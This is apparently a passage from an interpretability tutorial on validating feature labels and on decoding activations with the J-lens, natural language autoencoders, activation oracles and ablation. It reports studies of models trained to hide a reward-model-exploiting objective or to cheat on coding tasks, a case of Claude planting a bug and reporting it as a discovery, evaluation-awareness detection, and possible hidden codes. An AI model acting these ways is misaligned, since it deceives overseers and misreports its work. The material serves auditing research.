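A silent passage is a useful test only if a wrong label might fit it. Suppose the chatbot's feature fires on 1 passage in 1,000, always on praise for something the user made, while praise of any kind appears in 1 passage in 100. The label "praise" then has a precision of 10%. But only about 1 in 100 random silent passages would contain praise, so a perfect judge using this label would get about 99 out of 100 right, as well as all the firing ones. If the silent passages all contained praise for something else, the same judge would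 get them all wrong.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests. Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of text, and a random passage is unlikely to contain the token that activates a given feature. The test therefore doesn't show whether the feature responds to the token everywhere or only in a particular context. They suggest taking negatives from features with similar directions, and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels failed to distinguish such features. The 95% accuracy of Goodfire's neuron descriptions also came from a comparison with random text.

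For the chatbot, good near misses would include "brilliant sunshine", praise for a third party's business plan, and a neutral assessment of the user's own plan. An investigator can write a few dozen in an hour and check the feature's activation on each.

Near misses are much more common in such a test than in ordinary text, so the test understates precision in practice. To estimate precision in practice, the investigator can have the judge read 10,000 ordinary passages, which would cost about 60 cents at the prices Paulo and colleagues used. Many of the passages the judge flags will be mistakes, as the base-rate example shows, so someone should reread the flagged passages on which the feature did not activate and count against the label only those that do fit it.

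### High scores without reading the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how well simple rules could do on published tests without using the label or the words of the passage. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests had a flaw in how they placed the markers. In passages that activate a feature, they mark the tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. In silent passages, they mark as many tokens as have any activation in the activating passages on average, rounded up. Silent passages therefore carry more marks, with an average of 3.6 against 1.9 in activating passages.

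On 500 GPT-2 features, a rule that was given the number of marks in the silent passages, and answered "no" for any passage with that number, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. Language models given the labels reached 0.838. On another 500 features, a second rule without that information answered "no" for the passages with the most marks and still scored higher than the language models, 0.902 to 0.844. On 27 tests of Gemma features, the comparison between the second rule and the language models was inconclusive.

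Chen found a similar shortcut for simulation. Neuronpedia's stored snippets are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the activating ones peak on the ninth token. Always predicting activity on only the ninth token gives a correlation of 0.732.

These results do not show that the language models used the shortcuts. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. That judge was probably already responding to the text and the label. Shortcuts are more of a concern for a judge trained on such data. Chen trained a small one on the stored snippets, and without any labels it reached 83% of its score with them.

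Swapping labels between features is a simple way to test whether a judge is using them. On snippets cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right labels and 0.013 when given swapped ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models must have been using the labels, but correlations this low mean that the labels predicted only a small part of the activity.

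Chen did not find that the shortcuts changed which features scored best. But the test covered only 49 features and missed a shortcut Chen had planted, so it is weak evidence that published rankings are sound.

### Would the score be the same tomorrow?

Even a fair test can give a different result with different examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated tests on features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the labelling model or the wording of the label. It measured the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that came from lasting differences between features, and counted anything below 0.5 as poor.

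Detection held up well when only the labels were reworded, at 0.82 and 0.93 for the two models. Fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27, so its scores depended heavily on phrasing. Every test did badly when the examples were redrawn. Detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and simulation to slightly below zero. The ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the best ten on another about as much as chance would predict. This problem is easy to miss because average scores barely changed.

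By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, averaging detection scores over 5 draws on Pythia or 14 on Apertus would raise their reliability to 0.5. Averaging would not help simulation if its true reliability is zero. Some of the low figures may also reflect features that were about equally easy to label, because the measure can't find lasting differences between features that don't differ. In any case, a small gap between two features' scores on a single draw is no reason to trust one label over the other.

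Detection is a better default test than fuzzing, which is useful as a check on whether the label picks out the right words. Of the tests Paulo and colleagues compared, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But it is also the least stable under rewording and has the worst shortcut.

### Good scores from models that have learned nothing

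In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned no concepts. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the features' labels still scored about as well on fuzzing as labels for the trained model's features. The trained version had more of an advantage in smaller models.

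This is probably because a random network still treats the same token similarly each time, so a feature can detect it. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. They also found that features from random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

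A feature of a random network can therefore have a true label, such as "fires on the word 'station'". The experiment is strong evidence against using average scores to show that a dictionary has found what a model learned, but much weaker evidence against the labels themselves. Paulo and colleagues found that randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on detection and that labels for the features of an untrained SAE scored 0.54, compared with about 0.74 for a trained one. Chen cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random feature directions scored close to trained ones, so the margin may depend on the choice of random baseline.

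A similar check for a single label is to test whether a list of words predicts the feature's activity as well as the label does. If "brilliant", "impressive" and "excellent" activate the chatbot's feature wherever they appear, the feature represents those words, and the part of the label about the user's work is wrong.

### What people add

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three interpretability researchers diagnose 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the researchers could see 20 activating passages, labels from three language models, and three test scores for each label. Each researcher spent about two hours assigning between 85 and 106 features to a final category by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

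In all three sessions, about half the features (45 to 51%) ended up well explained, and most of the others (43 to 46% of the total) showed no coherent pattern. A better labelling model can't help with a feature that has no pattern. A rule based only on scores passed 58% of these patternless features as well explained. A stricter pass mark would have let fewer through but also rejected some good labels.

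To compare the methods, one of the paper's authors decided on reference answers for 233 of the features, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The measure was F1, averaged over the five diagnostic categories so that rare ones counted equally. The score-based rule reached 0.36 and the individual researchers 0.37 to 0.41. The researchers' results included both their judgements by hand, which scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's extensions of them, which scored 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three researchers' results gave 0.62. Careful reading seems more accurate than the score-based rule, but the percentages for the whole dictionary are rough, since they come mostly from the classifier.

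The researchers also noticed faults that testing one feature at a time would miss. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked right until someone read the two features' passages side by side. Testing labels against near misses taken from neighbouring features could catch such faults automatically.

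Reading order also affected the judgements. Kim and colleagues report that one researcher, who read the machine-written descriptions before the passages, later reversed three judgements. They attribute this to anchoring, which they did not see in the two researchers who formed their own view first.

People can also act as the judge. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, asked five medical experts to predict from a label whether a feature would fire on a given passage. The features came from an SAE trained on the vectors a medical search system uses to represent whole texts, not on a language model's inner layers. The experts' averaged answers were right on 27 of 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms. This shows that people can use good labels, but the researchers had picked the features from the 60 with the best scores. The test also included only 15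 passages where the feature did not fire, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%.

The same paper shows why a label needs testing on new material. With a language model as the judge, the labels' correlation with the features' activity was 0.44 on the collection of medical texts the labels came from, and 0.23 to 0.33 on five other collections.

Asking people whether a label fits the passages that activate a feature is a weaker test than asking them to use the label to predict which passages will activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the first test measures only recall, so the label "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that activates only on pets.

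### A minimum standard

van der Ben and colleagues propose that anyone publishing scores should report the corpus, the way they chose examples, the number of draws, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability. An investigator who plans to act on a label needs more than good reporting. The following seems the least to ask before accepting one:

1. Before seeing any label, a person reads 20 or so activating passages, from weak to strong, and writes down the pattern. If there is none, the feature gets no label.
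2. A judge tests the label by detection on at least 50 new activating passages and 50 near misses. Some of both should come from the kind of conversation in which the fault occurred.
3. The investigator reports the share of each kind that the judge got right, instead of one combined score. With 50 passages, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so anything much below that is hard to defend.
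4. The judge repeats the test with another feature's label. If the score does not fall to about chance, the judge is using something other than the label.
5. The label does better than a list of the feature's most common tokens, and better than any simple rule based on length, position or marks.
6. The result holds on several fresh draws of passages.
7. For a rare feature, the investigator also estimates precision on ordinary text and records it with the label.

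Testing labels this way takes a few days for the 30 features behind the chatbot's flattery, and most of that time is spent reading. It would be far too slow for a dictionary of 16,384 features, where automatic scores are useful for deciding which features to read first. A label that fails on near misses usually needs to be narrower, and one that misses activating passages needs to be broader. If neither change helps, the investigator should record that the feature has no reliable label and work directly from its passages.

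## Turning an activation directly into words

When a feature has no reliable label, the investigator can skip features and turn the activations from the flattering reply directly into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a ranked list of words for an activation. A natural language autoencoder writes a short description, while activation oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders answer questions about an activation in ordinary English. These methods save most of the work of collecting passages and drafting labels, but their output still needs testing because a fluent description can be wrong.

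### How the J-lens works

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because it applies the output matrix as if the later layers did nothing. The J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, first estimates what those layers would do. If we raise one entry of an activation at layer 14 by a tiny amount and run the rest of the model, every entry of the final vector shifts slightly, both at that token and at later ones. Dividing each shift by the amount we added gives one column of a matrix called the Jacobian, and repeating this for every other entry of the activation gives the other columns. For Llama 2 7B, the matrix would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. In practice, researchers compute the same numbers faster using gradients.

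A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes the words an activation generally makes the model more likely to say with whatever use that prompt makes of it. To keep only the general part, Anthropic's researchers average the Jacobian over a thousand passages of 128 tokens, and within each passage over all pairs of a starting token and a token at or after it. This gives one matrix *J* for each layer. The lens then reads an activation *h* as

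softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*Jh*))

where *W*ᵤ is the output matrix, norm is the rescaling the model always does before using that matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Replacing *J* with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

Suppose activations had two entries and the vocabulary had two words, "flattery" with output row (1, 0) and "invoice" with output row (0, 1). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens scores "flattery" 0.2 and "invoice" 2 for a middle-layer activation *h* of (0.2, 2). If the later layers swap the two entries on average, *Jh* is (2, 0.2), and the J-lens correctly ranks "flattery" first.

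*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that computing *J* requires no labels, and that ten passages are enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens. The tests used six sets of prompts on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out something it did not say. The J-lens recovered the unspoken concept more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though only modestly so on two. It also beat the tuned lens, an earlier correction that trains a matrix and an offset for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Because of that training, the tuned lens shows the answer early and misses the steps in between.

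Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) reports a small example on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. After the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" appeared in the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. In the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26.

Each word also has its own direction at each layer, which is its row of *W*ᵤ*J*. An investigator can score activations against a single word, as with a probe, or apply the lens to a neuron's output vector, as Shone and Dunlap did. The lens also works on SAE features. The passages that activated one feature most strongly were technical prose about bismuth, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, so a labeller would probably have written "technical exposition". The J-lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature turned out to be active on hoaxes and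 April Fools' papers, and on an artificial scenario that Anthropic uses to test Claude. When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction in that scenario, the number of replies in which Claude remarked that it was being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50.

### What the J-lens misses

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. In later layers it can output only single tokens, like the logit lens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "blackmail" as "black". Anthropic's researchers tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that stop just before it, and the researchers computed a direction from the average activation at the end of those passages. This lens finds "blackmail", but each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes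 gives the answer too early.

A list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. "User", "plan" and "praise" could mean that the user wants praise for a plan or that the user is praising someone else's. The words that stand out at any one moment also account for at most a tenth of the activation's variance, so most of what the model represents is missing from the list.

Some of what the lens misses affects behaviour. Hugging Face describes an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the J-lens directions for Spanish and French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. Its writing relied on a representation of the language that the lens doesn't capture. The lens could also miss a bad habit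 that training has made automatic, so the absence of "flattery" from the list would not show that the chatbot doesn't flatter users.

### J-lens readouts from models trained to misbehave

Anthropic trained a test model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. One supposed bias is that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the test model adds chocolate and conceals why. At the start of the test model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the J-lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when the J-lens was applied to a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when the logit lens was applied to the test model.

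A second test model was trained in three stages. It was first trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on such tasks, and finally went through safety training that only partly removed the behaviour. The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts and applied the lens to the word "I" at the start of the reply. When the prompt asked for a program that checks credit-card numbers, an ordinary model's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The cheating model's list was full of words like "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" at all three stages. On prompts that didn't involve coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem.

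Words of this kind were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before the model had learned to cheat. They may therefore show that a model associates itself with deception, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that it deceives anyone. The researchers also knew what to look for. In the first test model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among ordinary words like "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and an auditor with no suspicions could easily have missed them. Such signs would be easier to spot if the auditor compared the lists from before and after fine-tuning and read only the new words.

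The lens has also produced suggestive readouts from a released model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding session, Claude failed to find a bug and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where Claude changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before Claude had written anything about deception. Researchers read these sessions by hand, so we don't know how often "panic" appears when nothing is wrong.

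### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does the same job as a sparse autoencoder, but it represents an activation in prose instead of with a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an NLA from two copies of the model they were studying. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, the description contained most of the information in some form.

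The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The researchers replace the vector of one special token in the prompt with the rescaled activation. The verbaliser then describes the activation in four or five snippets, under 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original.

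The fraction of variance explained measures how well the activation is reconstructed. It equals 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained, the measure used for sparse autoencoders. Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both copies a warm start by training them on summaries. They cut passages at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what information in the passage a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though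 the reconstruction kept improving. However, the descriptions inherit Opus 4.5's assumptions about what information a model uses, and the researchers did not study how much this biases them.

Reinforcement learning does the rest. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns the reward

*r* = −|*h* − *ĥ*|²

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, so a description scores better the closer the reconstruction is. Suppose that, at the word "brilliant" in the chatbot's reply, a description about a business plan gives an error of 0.5, while one about praise for the user's own plan gives 0.3. Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to mention praise. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from readable text.

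The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the figure from 0.38 to 0.71. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, but some gains were small. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%.

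### Invented details and hidden codes

The reward does not require a description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions were true by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge every claim that the text could confirm or refute. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the theme of a passage were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. For example, on a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but also referred to a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

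Such errors probably persist because they help the reconstructor. For example, the name of a Korean chronicle points the reconstructor towards Korean history even if the text never mentions that chronicle. Consistent with this, deleting a false but related claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

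Repetition is a more practical guide. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. If nine out of ten descriptions mention praise and one mentions a bakery, the investigator should take the praise more seriously. But neighbouring activations have much in common, so the descriptions are not independent and can repeat the same mistake.

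The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which the order of the snippets or an odd choice of word carries information that a reader cannot see. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French. If a code depended on order or wording, the reconstruction should have become much worse. It became only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences worsened the reconstruction more, but condensing also removes ordinary information. These tests would miss a code that survives translation, such as a false name that regularly stands for something else.

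All these checks test claims about the text the model was reading. An investigator mainly wants to know whether claims about the model's own thinking are true, and there is no reference to check those against.

### Checking evaluation awareness without an answer key

One such claim is that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe this belief directly, so they changed how test-like a situation was and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed with it. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each token, and had a language model flag any description that referred to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript if at least one of its descriptions was flagged. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model agreed with them 97% of the time.

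They first compared tests with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never said it suspected a test.

They then rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the drops were small enough to be noise.

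In both comparisons, the text differs as well as any belief the model has about it. One of the flagged descriptions included the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", a reference to a well-known set of programming problems. A model could recognise the format of a problem without concluding that somebody is testing it.

In a third experiment, the researchers left the prompts unchanged and altered the activations. They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't, then added it to or subtracted it from Opus 4.6's activations while the model responded. Adding the direction raised the share of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the share. This shows that the NLA can detect the concept when the researchers add it, which is good evidence that the descriptions depend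 on more than the wording of the prompt.

The percentages mean little on their own, because sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise them. The method can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In a scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an executive, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA flagged it, because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant sentence in a response of several thousand tokens. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

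The J-lens provides a partial check on the NLA. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a score based on how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appear in the lens compared with 100 unrelated words. The score separated the positions the NLA had flagged from others with an AUROC of 0.853. It also rose and fell with the added direction in all six evaluations, and more realistic prompts lowered it in all eleven cases, clearly in eight. Two methods this different are unlikely to produce the same false details, but both could still be responding to the format of the prompt.

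### Asking an activation oracle

An NLA describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not include what the investigator wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer a particular question instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they changed the vector *h* at each placeholder to

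*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|

where *v* is the activation in question. The added part always has the same length as *h*, so the oracle can accept any vector, including the difference between two activations.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can create as many examples of it as they like. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, far less than training an NLA takes.

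The tests required information that was not in the text. Some models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, the researchers subtracted an original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy on the same harmless prompt, and asked the oracle what was happening in the text. The answers helped an AI agent work out what the fine-tuning had been about, such as risky financial advice. Trying this on the chatbot would take little effort if the flattery appeared after an update.

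Oracles often guess, and their answers don't show which ones are guesses. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the investigator could learn as much by reading the text.

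Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to reduce these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer them from the activations of the first part. On a new set of tests, where 0 means chance, this change alone raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding text written by the target model itself, activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435.

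Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. To check whether the chatbot is flattering the user, it is therefore better to ignore the answer and compare that gap with the gap on ordinary replies. For open questions, it helps to ask several times. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of answers were right. When the researchers asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but this gave an answer in fewer than one case in five.

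### Answers that can be traced to concepts

An oracle doesn't show what its answer was based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds a bottleneck to make this visible. An encoder reads each activation of Llama 3.1 8B and keeps the 16 most active concepts out of 32,768. A decoder, a fine-tuned copy of Llama, receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

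Most of the training uses web text. The researchers split passages into three 16-token pieces. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle piece, and the decoder learns to predict the last one. After 72 million tokens, they freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. The decoder did about as well on new kinds of questions as a similar decoder given the full activations, though compression hurts performance on some harder tasks. More web text may not help much, because the concepts' interpretability levelled off at around 100 million tokens.

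When Llama refused a harmful request, it usually gave the user's safety as the reason, while the decoder gave legal liability. The researchers looked up the active concepts and found some with labels about liability. This gives the investigator a specific hypothesis to test, but it doesn't prove that liability caused the refusal.

Tracing an answer in this way still depends on the concepts' labels, which a language model wrote from top-activating passages. In one case, the question for the decoder was whether Llama assumed that the user was male. Two of the relevant concepts were labelled "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'", though neither name appeared in the message. These concepts may respond to men in general. If so, the labels are too narrow, and someone checking the answer would have to work that out from the passages.

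### When to use a description instead of a label

The methods differ a good deal in what they need.

| Method | What it needs for training | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Up to 1,000 short passages, and gradients but no training | A ranked list of single tokens |
| Natural language autoencoder | Summaries by another model, then reinforcement learning on two copies of the target model | A description of several sentences |
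| Activation oracle | About a million examples, many with known answers | An answer to a question |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Tens of millions of tokens of web text, then questions with known answers | An answer and the concepts behind it |

Free text is most useful when the investigator doesn't yet know what to look for. An NLA then has an advantage over an oracle, because it doesn't need a question, which could hint at the answer. For example, when Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered an English message in Russian, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, though an investigator would have had little reason to ask about it. Free text can also express a relation that no single label would cover, such as "the user wrote the plan and wants approval".

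A word list is often enough, though. Anthropic's researchers gave an AI auditor either J-lens lists or NLA descriptions and had it judge 18 claims about Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. The auditor did about as well with the lists in four of the six. It did much worse with them on the Russian reply (6.0 out of 10, against 9.9 with the NLA) and on a case where it had to recognise that Claude had noticed a hidden reward (4.5 against 10). The researchers took the correct answers from the NLA results, which favoured the NLA. Since the J-lens takes so little compute, it makes sense to read it first and turn to an NLA when the words are suggestive but ambiguous.

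Fixed labels are better than free-text descriptions for counting and monitoring. An investigator can measure how often a feature labelled "praise for the user's work" is active on other text, and set a threshold for raising an alarm. Free-text descriptions are worded differently each time, so somebody has to decide whether "warm encouragement" in one means the same as "flattery" in another. They are also slow to produce. Describing every token of a 200-token reply with an NLA requires generating about 100,000 tokens, whereas a probe requires 200 dot products. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens unless the investigator selects parts of them.

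Some information may not come out in words. For instance, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger even though a probe can detect it. The choice of layer also affects the description. On Anthropic's test model with the hidden objective, an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms about reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

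For the chatbot, the investigator could run an NLA on the ten tokens before "brilliant" and look for recurring themes. If the user's apparent anxiety about the plan appears in most of the descriptions, the investigator has a new hypothesis that may not be evident from the text of the conversation. The investigator could then train a probe on matched pairs of messages that differ only in how anxious the user sounds, and apply it to other conversations, including ones where the chatbot gave honest criticism.

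## Showing that a labelled concept causes the behaviour

The investigator now has several labelled concepts that were active in the flattering reply, including praise for something the user made, business plans, and perhaps the user's anxiety. All three labels could be correct even if none of the concepts caused the fault. The praise feature may be active only because the chatbot has just written "brilliant", in which case it is a result of the flattery. The business-plan feature may be just as active when the chatbot gives honest criticism. The user's anxiety might soften the reply's tone without affecting its verdict on the plan.

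To find out which concept causes the flattery, the investigator shortlists candidates, estimates how much each contributed, and changes the most promising ones inside the model while it writes new replies. The investigator then makes changes of the same size along random directions to see how much of the effect any change of that size would produce.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a direction *d* from an activation *h*. If *d* has length 1, then

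*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

has a score of zero along *d* and is otherwise the same as *h*. Zero can be an unusual score, though. If ordinary text scores around 5 along *d*, setting the score to zero puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and its replies may change for that reason alone. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the score to its average:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* − *h̄*) · *d*)*d*

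where *h̄* is the average activation over a large and varied set of prompts.

The flattering reply in French from the section on dictionaries has the activation (2.7, 1.6, 0.1). If the average score along the flattery direction (1, 0, 0) is 0.7, mean ablation changes the activation to (0.7, 1.6, 0.1). This also lowers the French score from 2.9 to 1.7, because the French direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), overlaps with the flattery direction. With a sparse autoencoder, one can instead subtract only the flattery feature's contribution of 1.5. This gives (1.2, 1.6, 0.1) and a French score of 2, the strength the autoencoder had assigned to French.

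Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

A positive *α* strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The size of the change doesn't depend on how active the concept already was, so a large negative *α* can take the score far below its normal range.

The steering strength can also depend on the activation. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed a case in which GPT-6 Astra improved a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics without training it. Astra confirmed that the small model often got stuck repeating itself, built a direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, and edited the model's weights along that direction. The edit was equivalent to steering with a strength that varies linearly with the current activation. Ablation is also steering of this kind, with *α* = −*h*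 · *d*.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on the amount of a concept that was actually present. Positive steering is weaker evidence about the cause of a particular fault, because it only tests whether adding more of the concept can produce the behaviour. Adding a direction for sales talk could probably make a chatbot flatter people, even if sales talk played no part in the original flattering reply.

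Ablation can also miss a cause. If the user's anxiety and the user's authorship of the plan are each enough to make the chatbot flatter, ablating either one alone changes nothing. The investigator would have to ablate both to see the effect.

### Estimating each concept's contribution

Ablating every feature in a large dictionary separately takes too long. With 2 million features and 70 replies, it would take 140 million runs of the model. Attribution estimates the result of each ablation from one run per reply, plus one backward pass to compute gradients. The version below is from Dupre la Tour and Mossing's 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

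Let *L* be the model's log-loss on a reply, which is −log of the probability it gives that reply. Write *s* = *h* · *d* for the activation's score along *d*, and *s̄* = *h̄* · *d* for the average score. Mean ablation changes *s* to *s̄*. For a small change, the loss changes by roughly the slope times the size of the change:

*L*(*s̄*) − *L*(*s*) ≈ (*s̄* − *s*) × d*L*/d*s*

The gradient *g* lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of *h* increases, so the slope along *d* is *g* · *d*. Substituting this and writing *s* − *s̄* as (*h* − *h̄*) · *d* gives

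contribution = −(*g* · *d*)((*h* − *h̄*) · *d*)

Suppose that *g* · *d* = −0.4 for a flattering reply, and the activation is 3 above average along *d*. The contribution is −(−0.4) × 3 = +1.2. Setting the activation along *d* to its average should raise the loss by 1.2, making this reply about 3.3 times less likely (*e*^1.2 = 3.3).

A direction contributes only if its slope and excess are both nonzero. If the slope is zero, the concept may be very active, but the reply doesn't depend on it. If the excess is zero, the concept contributed nothing, though steering along it might still produce flattery. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend the gradient alone for finding directions that could cause a reply, and attribution for finding those that did. They also suggest computing attribution on replies the model wrote itself, because the model might never have produced a reply written by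 someone else.

Many concepts, such as the language of the conversation, raise the probability of any sensible reply. To cancel these out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take two replies to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract the concept's contribution to the second from its contribution to the first. If *g* · *d* is +0.1 for an honest reply to the same business plan, the contribution to that reply is −0.3 and the difference is 1.5. They then average the differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of replies.

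They use activations only from the prompt, which both replies share, so the excess of 3 is the same for both and only the gradients differ. The method therefore gives no credit to a feature that only responds to praise the chatbot has already written, but it also misses any concept that first becomes active partway through the reply.

### When the estimate fails

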